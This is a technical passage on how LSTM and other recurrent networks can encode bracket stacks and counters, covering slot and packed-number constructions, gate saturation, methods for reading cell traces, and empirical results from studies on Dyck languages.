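To push an opening bracket, the LSTM puts the bracket's code in the candidate for all m slots. The input gate is 1 only in the first free slot, so only that slot stores the code, and the forget gate is 1 everywhere, which keeps the older brackets. To pop, the LSTM sets the forget gate to 0 in the top slot and 1 elsewhere, and the candidate is 0, so nothing is added. The output gate blocks every slot below the top, so the hidden state contains only the most recent open bracket.

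With two bracket types and three slots, the network has six cells. The table below shows their values as the network processes the string `([])`. In each pair, the first number is for round brackets and the second for square ones. Both cells in a slot have the same gate values, so the table lists each gate once per slot.

| Symbol | Candidate in every slot | Input gate | Forget gate | Cell state | Output gate | Hidden state |
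|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | (1, 0) (0, 0) (0, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | (0.76, 0) (0, 0) (0, 0) |
| `[` | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | (1, 0) (0, 1) (0, 0) | 0, 1, 1 | (0, 0) (0, 0.76) (0, 0) |
| `]` | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | (1, 0) (0, 0) (0, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | (0.76, 0) (0, 0) (0, 0) |
| `)` | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | (0, 0) (0, 0) (0, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) (0, 0) (0, 0) |

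The value 0.76 is tanh(1). After the second symbol, the round bracket is no longer in the hidden state, but the cell state still holds it. It returns to the hidden state at the third symbol, when the square bracket closes and the output gate of slot 1 reopens.

The hidden state therefore encodes the depth and the type of the top bracket, but not the types of the brackets underneath, so it is the same after `([` and `[[`. In this small network, the cell state can hold 15 different stacks, while the hidden state takes only seven values: one for the empty stack and one for each of the two bracket types in each of the three slots.

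### How the gates find the top

The gates receive only the current symbol and the previous hidden state, in which the one non-zero slot marks where the top was. Each gate adds up a few terms and multiplies the sum by a large constant, so that σ gives 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. The sums for slot j are:

| Gate | Constant | Effect of the symbol | Effect of the previous top |
|---|---|---|---|
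| input, slot 1 | -0.5 | +1 for an opening bracket | -1 if any slot was occupied |
| input, later slots | -1.5 | +1 for an opening bracket | +1 if the top was in slot j - 1 |
| forget | +1.5 | -1 for a closing bracket | -1 if the top was in slot j |
| output | +0.5 | +1 for a closing bracket | -1 if the top was in slot j or j + 1, -2 if it was further up |

The forget gate's sum is negative only if the symbol is a closing bracket and slot j was the top. In every other case it is at least 0.5. The input gate of a later slot works the same way with the signs reversed, so it opens only if both of its conditions hold.

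The output gate is harder to set because it depends on where the top will be after the current step, which is computed by the weights from the old position and the symbol. In the example, the top is in slot 1 when `[` arrives, so the sum for slot 1 is 0.5 - 1 = -0.5 and that slot's gate closes. When `]` arrives, the top is in slot 2, so the sum for slot 1 is 0.5 + 1 - 1 = 0.5 and the gate opens.

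The candidate depends only on the current symbol because the recurrent weights that would feed the previous hidden state into it are all zero, so the gates alone manage the stack. Hewitt and colleagues needed twice as many units for a simple recurrent network. That network always keeps the top of the stack in slot 1, so every push or pop shifts the whole stack by one slot. The two shifts need different matrices, but the network has only one recurrent matrix. It therefore keeps the result of a push and the result of a pop in separate areas of memory and clears whichever does not apply.

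The construction ends with an output layer that turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next symbol. It allows a closing bracket only if the top slot holds its type, an opening bracket unless slot m is occupied, and the end of the string only if the hidden state is zero. After `([`, the three legal symbols `(`, `[` and `]` each get a probability of about one third. For k types, Hewitt and colleagues set the cutoff between legal and illegal symbols at 1/(2(k + 1)), which is one sixth for the two types in this example.

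### Where the slots fail

The proof covers only legal strings. The forget gate responds to any closing bracket, whatever its type, so the illegal string `(]` leaves the stack empty, just as `()` does. The network gives `]` a low probability beforehand but keeps no record of the mistake. To accept or reject whole strings, it would need an extra flag cell, like the one a single counter needs to reject `())(`.

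When all three slots of a three-slot stack are full, another opening bracket exceeds the maximum depth and leaves the cell state unchanged. But the output gates all close, as if the top of the stack had moved to a fourth slot. This makes the hidden state zero, which the output layer treats as an empty stack, so the network predicts that the string may end even though four brackets are open.

Slots are less vulnerable to drift than counters because a counter carries its errors through the whole string, whereas a slot starts again from 1 with each new bracket. If the forget gate is 0.99 instead of 1, a stored 1 decays to 0.65 after 43 steps. Below about that level, the output gate can expose a lower slot by mistake when a bracket closes. The LSTM can therefore handle a string of any length if every bracket closes soon enough.

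### How many units a stack needs

One-hot slots take mk units. That is economical for two types of bracket but expensive for a large vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues therefore also give a compact code, which takes

$$
3m\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - m
$$

units, where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The compact code gives each type a binary number, but the number alone is not enough because the output layer can only take weighted sums. As *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs* explains, 1111 has a 1 everywhere that 0001 does, so a sum meant to detect 0001 scores at least as high when the slot holds 1111 as when it holds 0001. The code therefore stores each number together with its negation, which swaps the 0s and 1s. Comparing two such codes counts the digits on which they agree, and only identical codes agree on all of them.

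A third group of units, one fewer than the number of binary digits, each hold -1 whenever the slot is occupied. The values in every occupied slot therefore add up to 1, as in the one-hot code, so the gates can detect the top in the same way. Each slot has 3⌈log₂ k⌉ − 1 units in total. For two bracket types this is two units per slot, and the compact code is identical to the one-hot code in the trace above. The compact code uses fewer units than the one-hot code only from twelve types upwards.

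Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a vocabulary of 100,000 symbols, each treated as a type of bracket, and a depth of 3. Numbering 100,000 symbols takes 17 binary digits, so the LSTM needs 3 × 3 × 17 - 3 = 150 units.

| Construction | Units | 100,000 types, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a separate unit for each combination of stack and symbol | about k^(m+1) | 10²⁰ |
| LSTM with one-hot slots | mk | 300,000 |
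| simple recurrent network with compact code | 6m⌈log₂ k⌉ - 2m | 300 |
| LSTM with compact code | 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ - m | 150 |

The best earlier general method known at the time needs a number of units that grows as k^(m/2), which would be about 32 million here. An ordinary LSTM has hundreds of units, so its size does not rule out a stack of this kind. LSTMs of the size given by the formula also learned bracket languages from samples, although that alone does not show they used slots.

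No other method can do much better. Since a network must distinguish all k^m stacks of depth m, the limit on depth derived earlier also sets a minimum for d, the number of units that store p bits each:

$$
d \ge \frac{m \log_2 k}{p}.
$$

This minimum and the compact code both grow in proportion to m log k, so Hewitt and colleagues call the construction optimal up to a constant factor.

That factor depends on the precision of the numbers. The stack in the example contains about 49.8 bits of information, so it would need at least 50 units if each stored one bit, a third of what the construction uses, and at least two if each stored 32 bits. The slots use each cell almost as a switch and leave most of its precision unused, so a single cell might be able to store many brackets.

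### A stack packed into one number

One number can hold a whole stack if each bracket occupies its own digits. Let s be the number, with s = 0 for the empty stack. The two pushes are

$$
\text{for } (:\; s \to \frac{s}{4} + \frac{1}{4} \qquad\qquad \text{for } [:\; s \to \frac{s}{4} + \frac{3}{4}
$$

Dividing by 4 moves the older brackets to less significant digits, and the added fraction writes the new bracket in the first place. The prefixes `([` and `[(`, which no set of bracket counts can tell apart, get different values:

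| Prefix | First push | Second push |
|---|---|---|
| `([` | 0.25 | 0.25/4 + 0.75 = 0.8125 |
| `[(` | 0.75 | 0.75/4 + 0.25 = 0.4375 |

If the top bracket is round, s is at least 0.25 and below 0.5, and if it is square, s is at least 0.75 and below 1. A threshold of 0.6 therefore separates the two types at any depth. To pop a bracket, the network reverses the push by replacing s with 4s - 1 for a round bracket or 4s - 3 for a square one. For example, if s is 0.8125, a closing square bracket changes it to 4 × 0.8125 - 3 = 0.25, the value for a single round bracket.

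*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) uses an encoding of this kind to prove that recurrent networks whose states are rational numbers can simulate any Turing machine. Such proofs assume that the states have as many digits as the computation requires.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision. Each push takes two bits, which explains the limit of roughly 15 pushes that Weiss and colleagues estimated for a 32-bit number. Only 24 of the 32 bits hold significant digits, so storage is exact for the first 12 pushes. After that, the network loses the oldest brackets first but can still read the top of the stack.

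Small errors are a more serious problem, because every pop multiplies them by 4. An error of 0.001 in s is harmless at first, but after four pops it is 0.256, large enough for one bracket type to be mistaken for the other. In the slot construction, popping a bracket leaves the errors in the other slots unchanged.

### Why an LSTM cannot simply pop a packed number

An LSTM's gates can do the push directly. With the forget gate at 0.25, the input gate at 1 and the candidate at 0.25 or 0.75, the cell update is the formula above. The gates can't pop directly, because popping multiplies the old value by 4 and a forget gate never exceeds 1. Weiss and colleagues noted the same asymmetry in the GRU, whose gate can divide a stored value but cannot undo the division.

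The multiplication has to go through the candidate instead, whose recurrent weights can have any size. With the forget gate at 0 and the other gates at 1, an LSTM computes its new cell value as a simple recurrent network would, so a recurrent weight of 4 could replace s with approximately 4s - 1. The forget gate could also stay at 1 while the candidate adds 3s - 1, since s + (3s - 1) is also 4s - 1.

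On both routes the stored number passes through tanh twice, once on its way into the hidden state and once in the candidate. This distorts it enough to make the first pop fail. The value 0.8125 appears in the hidden state as 0.671, and 4 × 0.671 - 3 is about -0.32 instead of 0.25. To avoid this, the network would have to store the whole stack on a much smaller scale, where tanh(x) is almost equal to x. At a hundredth of the original scale, a single tanh changes the number by at most 0.003%. But later pops multiply these errors too, so a deeper stack would need an even smaller scale.

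Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, worked out two ways around the problem. For networks with ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit, they used one unit for the result of a push and another for the result of a pop. For n bracket types, they wrote the stack as a number in base 2n + 1 and used only the even digits, which leaves a gap between neighbouring types. Two more units detect a closing bracket of the wrong type, and another two record the error. These six units recognise nested brackets of any number of types at any depth, as long as the numbers have unlimited precision.

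The GRU cannot multiply by more than 1 either, so Korsky and Berwick made both units shrink. A reference unit shrinks by a fixed factor at every symbol. The stack unit shrinks by more than that at a push and by less at a pop, so it grows relative to the reference when a bracket closes. Dividing the stack unit by the reference unit recovers the stack. An LSTM's forget gates could shrink its cell values in the same way.

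In this construction, the numbers shrink with the length of the string, even if the stack stays shallow. In the example with two bracket types, the reference unit shrinks by a factor of 3,125 at every symbol and is about 10⁻²⁸ after eight. After eleven symbols it would fall below the normal range of 32-bit floating-point numbers. The proof also needs infinitely large weights and an output function that can divide. It shows what is possible with ideal numbers, but an LSTM that learned from examples is very unlikely to work this way.

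### Counting around fixed points

Simple recurrent networks learned something close to a packed number in experiments that predate most of the work on LSTM counters. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained networks with only two hidden units to predict the next symbol in strings such as `aaabbb`. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) continued this work in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*. These networks have no cell that can rise without limit, so they cannot count in steps of 1.

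These networks count by their distance from a fixed point, a state that stays the same when the network reads a given symbol again. Suppose each a halves the distance to that point. Starting from 1, three a's reduce the distance to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. If each b then doubles it, the distance returns to 1 after three b's, and the network can predict the end of the string. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, compare this to winding up a spring in one dimension and unwinding it in another.

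The two rates must be exact reciprocals. If each a halves the distance but each b multiplies it by only 1.9, the distance after 14 of each is about half what it should be, an error of roughly one b. Precision also limits how high the count can go. Halving uses one bit per symbol, so a number with 24 significant bits can hold a count of up to about 24. A slower rate allows higher counts. If each a reduces the distance by a tenth, the same number can hold a count of up to about 158, but neighbouring counts are then closer together at the start, so noise is more likely to confuse them.

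In trained networks, the state usually approaches the fixed point less directly than in this example. It may jump from one side to the other in smaller and smaller swings, or spiral around the point. Training often fails to produce such a solution, and further training can destroy one. Wiles and colleagues expect noise to make these networks fail gradually, with mistakes becoming more likely as strings get longer.

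The packed stack is also a fixed-point counter, but it has two fixed points, one for each bracket type. Pushing round brackets repeatedly moves s towards 1/3, through 0.25, 0.3125 and 0.328, and each push leaves a quarter of the remaining distance. Pushing square brackets repeatedly moves s towards 1. When the stack holds both types, the order of the brackets determines the path s takes between the two points.

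Some trained networks have learned something between a counter and a stack. Rodriguez and Wiles (1997), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, trained a network on a simple palindrome language, in which the second half of a string mirrors the first. The network counted differently depending on the symbol it was reading, and it could copy and store counts as well as raise and lower them. Rodriguez (2001), in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting*, found similar solutions for a wider range of languages. Since simple recurrent networks can learn to keep more than one count without a separate slot for each, there is reason to look for packed values in LSTMs too.

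### What each kind of memory would look like in a recording

Counters, slots and packed numbers use the gates very differently, so a recording of the gates and cells should show which scheme a network uses, at least if it follows one of them closely.

| | Counter | Slots | Packed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell values | whole steps with no upper limit | 0 or 1, in different cells at each depth | fractions that change less at each level |
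| Forget gate at an opening bracket | 1 | 1 | about 0.25 |
| Forget gate at a closing bracket | 1 | 0 in the top slot, 1 elsewhere | 0 or 1, with the old value fed into the candidate |
| Input gate at an opening bracket | 1 | 1 in a single slot | 1 |
| Values after `([` and `[(` | the same | different cells switched on | 0.8125 and 0.4375 |
| Behaviour on very deep strings | error builds up | sudden failure at depth m + 1 | oldest brackets lost first |

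The input gate of a slot is the easiest of these signs to recognise. It opens only when a bracket arrives at one particular depth, whereas the input gate of a counter opens for every bracket it counts. Another sign is the candidate's recurrent weights, which can all be zero in a slot stack but not in a packed stack that pops by multiplying.

A packed number is easy to overlook in a plot. As four round brackets open, it goes through 0.25, 0.3125, 0.328 and 0.332, and on an ordinary scale the last two points are so close that the cell appears to have stopped responding. The changes that matter are in the third decimal place, and they become visible again only as the brackets close. In a language model, a single unit that stored whether each of several nouns was singular or plural would be a small-scale version of the same encoding.

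Comparing strings that differ only in their oldest bracket helps distinguish a slot stack from a packed number. In a slot stack, having `(` rather than `[` at the bottom makes a difference of 1 in the cells of slot 1, however many brackets follow, but the difference disappears from the hidden state once another bracket covers it. In a packed number, the difference remains visible in the hidden state but shrinks from 0.5 with nothing on top to 0.125 with one more bracket and about 0.03 with two. A difference that shrinks by the same factor with every push and grows back by that factor with every pop is strong evidence of packing.

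A trained network may not follow any of these schemes exactly. It may spread one slot across several cells, or it may keep the top bracket in one group of cells and only a count of the rest in another. A network of the second kind would behave like the slot stack on shallow strings, but its cell state would be the same after `([[` and `[([`, which have the same top bracket and the same counts.

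## Recording and reading gates and cells

To find out which of these schemes a trained network uses, a researcher runs it one symbol at a time and saves the three gates, the candidate, the cell state and the hidden state of every cell at every step. Common libraries return the hidden state at each step but the cell state only at the end of the string, so the researcher usually has to recompute the other values from the weights. The researcher can check the recomputed values using the update equation for the cell state.

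The cell state matters most for counters, since the hidden state saturates at low counts. Dave and colleagues point out that this saturation helps the counter because steady hidden values keep the gates steady, but it also leaves the final classifier with little information.

### How often the gates saturate

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, call a gate left-saturated when its value is below 0.1 and right-saturated when it is above 0.9. They calculated the fraction of steps each gate spent in each range. A cell keeps its value for a long time if its forget gate is nearly always right-saturated, and has almost no memory if that gate is nearly always left-saturated.

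These thresholds are too loose for judging a counter. A forget gate of 0.9 loses more than half of a stored value in seven steps, and adding 1 at each step can never take a cell with that gate beyond 10. For counting, the forget gate's average and largest distances from 1 are more useful to report.

Ordinary training does not guarantee that gates saturate, meaning that their values are near 0 or 1. *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training* (2018) introduced a method that encourages saturation by adding noise to the inputs of the forget and input gates during training, so that values near 0 or 1 work best. The method does not add noise to the output gates because they usually need intermediate values.

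### Changes by symbol

The next step is to tabulate how much each cell changes at each input symbol. The change has two parts:

$$
c_t - c_{t-1} = i_t\,\tilde{c}_t - (1 - f_t)\,c_{t-1}
$$

The first part is what the cell writes and the second is what it loses. In an exact counter the loss is zero and the amount written depends only on the symbol. With two bracket types, some ideal cells would change as follows:

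| What the cell stores | `(` | `)` | `[` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| depth | +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 |
| open round brackets | +1 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| opening brackets so far | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| position in the string | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| a round bracket in slot 2 | +1 or 0 | -1 or 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average change for a symbol can hide a dependence on something besides the symbol. The slot cell in the last row, for example, would average some fraction between 0 and 1 at `(`, but its changes would vary widely from one `(` to the next. Plotting the change against the old cell value, separately for each symbol, also reveals leaks. If the gates are constant, the points form a straight line with a slope of f - 1, so a forget gate of 0.99 gives a slope of -0.01.

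The researcher then compares each cell with the depth and with the number of open brackets of each type. Correlation is a convenient first measure, but it ignores step size, so a cell that moves by 0.3 per bracket can correlate perfectly with the depth. Correlation can also be high for a quantity the cell doesn't track. In Shuffle-2, if the two counts vary independently and by the same amount, a cell that counts only round brackets has a correlation of 0.71 with the total depth. Fitting the cell to both counts at once distinguishes the two cases, because the fitted weights are equal for a cell that tracks depth, while one weight is zero for a cell that counts only round brackets.

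All of this needs repeating on strings longer than those in training, where drift becomes visible, and on networks trained from other random seeds.

### Why single cells are worth examining

A network could in principle store a count in a combination of cells, but the LSTM's equations treat individual cells differently from mixtures, because each gate value multiplies one cell and tanh acts on each cell separately.

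Swapping two cells doesn't change the network's behavior, as long as their weights move with them. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) lists what has to move: each cell's rows in the four input matrices and the four recurrent matrices, its four biases, and the columns that multiply its hidden value in the recurrent matrices and the next layer.

A cell can also change sign. Negating the weights and the bias that produce its candidate turns its value c into -c. Since tanh(-c) = -tanh(c), its hidden value changes sign too, and negating every weight applied to the hidden value cancels the effect. The gate values don't change. A network with ten cells therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰ equivalent versions, or about 3.7 billion, but all of them contain the same ten traces apart from order and sign.

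Replacing an LSTM's cells with linear combinations of them does not generally preserve its computation. Suppose one cell holds a and has a forget gate of 1, while another holds b and has a forget gate of 0. After forgetting, they hold a and 0. If the cells stored the sum s = a + b and the difference d = a - b instead, both would have to become a, which is (s + d)/2. Each new value would depend on both old ones, but a forget gate can only scale its own cell. Even if both forget gates were always 1, the tanh applied to each cell would prevent this replacement, because tanh(a + b) is not generally tanh(a) + tanh(b).

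The tanh restricts simple recurrent networks in a similar way, as Dräger (2026) notes in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*. However, a network's weights may be able to vary much more if it only has to behave the same on one task. In a 72-unit network trained to replay a sequence, removing one set of couplings between mixtures of units left accuracy at 1.00, while removing another reduced it to 0.64. The experiments suggest that networks with very different weights can do the same task equally well, though Dräger did not test LSTMs.

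So a count may still be spread over several cells. In the simplest case, two cells both follow the depth, one in steps of 0.3 and the other in steps of 0.7. A less obvious case is a pair of cells with these steps:

| | Opening bracket | Closing bracket |
|---|---|---|
| cell A | +0.6 | -0.2 |
| cell B | +0.4 | -0.8 |
| sum | +1 | -1 |

The sum of the two cells is an exact depth counter, but neither cell looks like one. After many completed pairs, A has drifted far up and B far down. This drift also makes the count hard for the network to use, because the hidden state contains the tanh of each cell separately. With no completed pairs, one open bracket raises the sum of the two hidden values from 0 to 0.92. After ten completed pairs, it raises the sum by only 0.0013. Keeping the count in one cell avoids this problem, which may be one reason trained networks often do so.

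The order and sign of cells are arbitrary, so cell 7 in one network has no particular relation to cell 7 in another. Cells in networks with different seeds have to be matched by what they do. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) ranks units by how strongly they correlate with units in other networks, which may differ in seed, training data or architecture. For LSTM counters, the comparison should ignore the sign of the correlation.

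### Readable cells in real text

Karpathy and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to demonstrate readable long-range cells in LSTMs trained on real text. They trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and in the Linux kernel source code (about 6.2 million). The LSTMs had one to three layers, and the single-layer networks had up to 512 cells.

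One cell's value started high at the beginning of each line and fell with every character until the next line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside the parentheses after an `if`, or inside strings and comments. Another became more active as the code's indentation increased.

The quote cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first developed on short quotations and then generalized to longer ones. To keep half of its value over 230 steps without rewriting it, a cell needs a forget gate of about 0.997, which is above the 0.9 threshold for saturation.

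In their saturation plots, Karpathy and colleagues found several forget gates that were right-saturated almost all the time, so those cells could add up their inputs with little loss. No forget gate was consistently left-saturated, and no output gate was always open or always shut. In three-layer networks, the gates of the upper two layers were often close to 0 or 1, but those of the first layer were mostly in between. They found this in all their models but could not explain it.

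*Distributed Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (2017) used the same thresholds on a two-layer LSTM that classifies radio signals. The network's first-layer forget gates were never right-saturated, and many first-layer cells followed the incoming waveform. A search for counters in a multi-layer network should therefore include the upper layers.

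Most cells had no clear interpretation. Karpathy estimated that about 5% had learned something interesting and readable. The plots show only selected examples. Their colors represent tanh(c) instead of c, so the plots can reveal a flag that switches on and off but are poorly suited to checking an integer counter.

The indentation cell is also hard to interpret because the number of tabs at the start of a line of C code usually matches the number of open braces. The cell could be counting tabs since the last line break without storing anything about braces. Testing the cell on incorrectly indented code would help distinguish the two explanations.

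The networks' predictions provide some indirect support. Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a model that uses only the previous 20 characters. The LSTM predicted closing braces only slightly better when the matching opening brace was within 20 characters. Its advantage was much larger at distances from 20 to about 60 characters and slowly declined beyond that. An exact brace counter would not lose accuracy with distance in this way, though it could not predict every closing brace, since a block of code can end at many points. The team did not remove any cells to see whether these predictions depended on them.

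### What the input gate adds

Chen (2017), in *Exploring LSTMs*, used artificial strings to relate cell traces to the gates that produce them. A one-layer LSTM with ten cells learned to continue strings such as `aaaaaXbbbbb` that had at most ten a's. It counted correctly up to 18, but after 19 a's it produced only 18 b's. One cell tracked the count, and its input gate and candidate were almost constant in each half of the string, as expected if every step is the same size. Four of the ten hidden values were zero throughout the first half.

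In a harder task, Chen scattered X's among the a's, as in `aaXaXaaYbbbbb`. The network had to count the a's, ignore the X's and produce the right number of b's after the Y. The value of cell 20 rose until the Y and then fell. Its input gate shut at each X, while its candidate was fully active.

The cell trace alone could not have shown this. A cell can stay level at an X because its input gate is shut or because its candidate is zero, and the trace looks the same in both cases. The difference matters when the gate does not shut completely. If the input gate is at 0.02, fifty X's add a whole extra count when the candidate is at 1, but add nothing when it is zero. The recording therefore suggests adding a long run of X's to see whether the network produces too many b's, a test that the cell trace would not suggest.

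The forget gate gives similar information. In the TOPBOTS version of the post, Chen shows a cell that stores whether a string began with an A. Its forget gate stays open while the network reads a run of filler x's, then closes when the network is ready to produce the final a.

Chen also found a cell in the counting network that was active only at the Y. Its value there depended on the number of a's, and strings with the same number gave values within 0.1% of each other. Over all steps, this cell would correlate only weakly with the count, so a search based on that correlation would probably miss it. Comparing cells with the count separately at each kind of symbol would find it.

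### Counts in parsed newspaper text

Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, measured gates and cells in networks trained on natural text. They used *Wall Street Journal* sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection in which linguists have marked the phrases of each sentence. They turned these phrase structures into brackets and trained one-layer LSTMs to predict the next token in five versions of the text:

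| Version | What the network reads | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Paren | plain brackets | 100 |
| Paren+W | plain brackets and words | 1,000 |
| Tag | brackets labelled with phrase types | 200 |
| Tag+W | labelled brackets and words | 1,000 |
| Words | words only | 1,000 |

They also trained networks on the brackets in Lisp programs. According to their equations, the gates receive the old cell state as well as the hidden state, so the gates could respond directly to depths that tanh makes indistinguishable in the hidden state.

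Even in the network trained only on words, most forget gate values were close to 0 or 1. The amount a cell writes, which is the input gate times the candidate, was usually close to -1, 0 or 1. As a result, the cell values clustered around whole numbers, which Shibata and colleagues call semi-quantization. To check how much information lay between the clusters, they rounded the written amounts using thresholds of ±0.9 and used the rounded values to find the words most similar to "her". The search still found words with a similar grammatical role, such as "his", "my" and "the".

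This is evidence that the saturated LSTM approximately describes networks trained on real text. But a value near a whole number is not necessarily a bracket count, because the cell may be adding up some other feature of the words.

The evidence for depth counters comes from the networks that read brackets. In each network, Shibata and colleagues looked for the cell most correlated with depth. The highest correlation was 0.9969 for Paren, 0.9978 for Paren+W and 0.9995 for Lisp. In plots of dozens of sentences, this cell moved in steps of about 1 and ended near -2 regardless of the sentence, so the network could detect the end of a sentence from one cell. The corresponding hidden value varied much more, especially when the text included words.

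A correlation of 0.9969 still allows noticeable errors. The unexplained part of the cell's variation has a standard deviation about 8% as large as the cell's own. If the cell's standard deviation were 5 brackets, a typical error would be 0.4 brackets.

With labelled brackets, no single cell followed the depth of one phrase type so closely. The values of the best cells for noun phrases and verb phrases rose with depth on average but varied considerably. A weighted sum of all the cells followed depth much more closely, and its correlation with verb-phrase depth was 0.983 for Tag and 0.995 for Tag+W.

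Shibata and colleagues then trained a classifier to decide whether a word was inside a verb phrase, with a penalty that made it use fewer cells. Guessing would be right about 70% of the time.

| Version | Cells used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | 82 of 200 | 99.6% |
| Tag | 21 of 200 | 98% |
| Tag | 5 of 200 | 91% |
| Tag+W | 134 of 1,000 | 99.96% |
| Tag+W | 51 of 1,000 | 99.1% |
| Tag+W | 12 of 1,000 | 87% |

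The information was therefore spread over several cells but not the whole network. We would expect this from the symmetry argument, which makes single cells a natural place for a count but does not rule out shared ones. In the network that read only words, the cells still correlated with phrase depth, but the predictions were less accurate.

### False positives

A cell that tracks position or length can look like a depth counter. While brackets only open, depth and position are identical, so a plot of the first half of `(((())))` cannot distinguish them. Comparing strings of equal length but different depth can distinguish them. For example, the position is 4 after both `((((` and `()()`, but the depth is 4 after the first and 0 after the second.

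A cell found in several networks may still be a position counter, because position is useful in many tasks and many networks learn to encode it. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) ranked units in translation networks by how well they matched units in other networks, and several of the top units encoded the word's position in the sentence.

Searching many cells and reporting only the best also biases the result. Among 1,000 cells unrelated to depth, the best will typically still have a correlation of about 0.33 with it over 100 independent steps, and about 0.7 over 20. Cell values change slowly when forget gates are near 1, so a trace of 100 steps may contain only as much information as 20 independent ones. The correlations above 0.99 that Shibata and colleagues found are far too high to have arisen by chance, but a correlation of 0.6 from a short plot might well have. Choosing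 the cell on one set of strings and measuring its correlation on another removes this bias.

Testing on new strings cannot show whether a correlation comes from the network's design or from what it learned. Even with random weights, an LSTM cell usually responds differently to opening and closing brackets and keeps a fading sum of the most recent ones, which is related to nesting depth. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a trained network with randomly weighted versions. It gives the example of a randomly initialized language model in which some activation components correlated significantly with the sentiment of film reviews because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

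The same procedure works for LSTM counters. A researcher finds the cell in the trained network whose state correlates most strongly with depth, then repeats the whole search in 20 networks with random weights. If the trained network's best correlation is higher than all 20 others, the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Examining only a few chosen strings or steps can also mislead. Chen trained a network to copy three letters after a marker, as in `baaXbaa`, and looked at its units when it read the marker. One unit seemed to store whether the sequence began with b. Over the whole string, however, it was active whenever the next letter to produce was b. The two explanations give the same result at the marker because the next letter there is the first letter of the sequence.

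Searching a whole data set makes such mistakes easier to catch. *LSTMVis* (2016) presents a tool for this. A user marks a stretch of text, finds the cells active there and looks for other places where the same cells are active. The paper tests the tool on parentheses nested up to four levels deep and reports several units that seemed to follow the nesting. But the strings also contained digits that stated the current level, so a unit could have copied the level from the last digit instead of counting parentheses.

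Gate plots can mislead in the opposite way to Chen's counter. When an input gate is open but the candidate is near zero, the cell writes almost nothing, although a plot of the gate alone suggests that it is storing every symbol. *Learning Recurrent Binary/Ternary Weights* (2018) found this pattern in an LSTM with weights restricted to two values. Its input and output gates tended to let everything through, while its candidates tended to block all information. Plotting the input gate times the candidate avoids both mistakes, because the product is the amount that enters the cell.

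## What trained LSTMs do when counting is not enough

Suzgun and colleagues, whose LSTMs learned Dyck-1 and Shuffle-6 almost perfectly, also trained networks on Dyck-2. They kept the ten runs, the string lengths and the all-or-nothing scoring of their counting experiments, and used 10,000 training strings and four units per network. The median percentages of correct strings were as follows, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets:

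| Network | Training strings | New strings, 2–50 symbols | New strings, 52–100 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 14.74 (4.37–31.67) | 12.21 (2.96–27.46) | 0.01 (0–0.46) |
| GRU | 28.71 (7.78–53.34) | 25.08 (5.38–49.06) | 0.05 (0–1.56) |
| LSTM | 35.82 (19.76–52.13) | 31.29 (16.58–48.24) | 0.20 (0–1.46) |

No LSTM got more than 48.24% of the short strings or 1.46% of the long ones right. LSTMs had a clear lead over GRUs on counting tasks, but here the best GRU run was slightly ahead of the best LSTM run.

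The LSTMs did almost as badly on their own training strings, so they failed to fit the task. Their size may be one reason. With two bracket types, the slot construction needs two units per level, so four units can hold only two open brackets, but a random balanced string of 50 brackets reaches a depth of about 7 on average.

The scoring rule makes the LSTMs' individual predictions look less accurate than they were. A network that is right at 98.5% of positions, with its errors spread independently, gets only 47% of 50-symbol strings entirely right. But it would get 22% of 100-symbol strings entirely right, so the LSTMs must have made errors more often on the long strings.

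Suzgun and colleagues plotted one network's cell values on a long repetitive string and on a deeply nested one. The values cycled regularly on the repetitive string and rose and fell in a complicated way on the nested one. They interpret this as a complex counting strategy that fails, but the plots support that interpretation only loosely. A network that only counts must confuse prefixes such as `([` and `[(`, and they did not report whether this one did.

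LSTMs can learn Dyck-2 from examples when they have an external stack. In *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) added one to LSTMs, which then learned languages with up to six bracket types.

### Predicting only the last bracket

LSTMs do far better when they predict only the final bracket of a string. Skachkova, Trost and colleagues (2018), in *Closing Brackets with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the next symbol in 131,072 bracket strings, then tested them on predicting the missing last bracket of 10,000 test strings. The LSTM was right at least 99.96% of the time with one, two or four bracket types. Most of the strings were short, with an average length of about 8 in the harder setting, but the LSTM remained almost perfect on the longest ones. The GRU's accuracy fell on strings of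 more than about 20 symbols.

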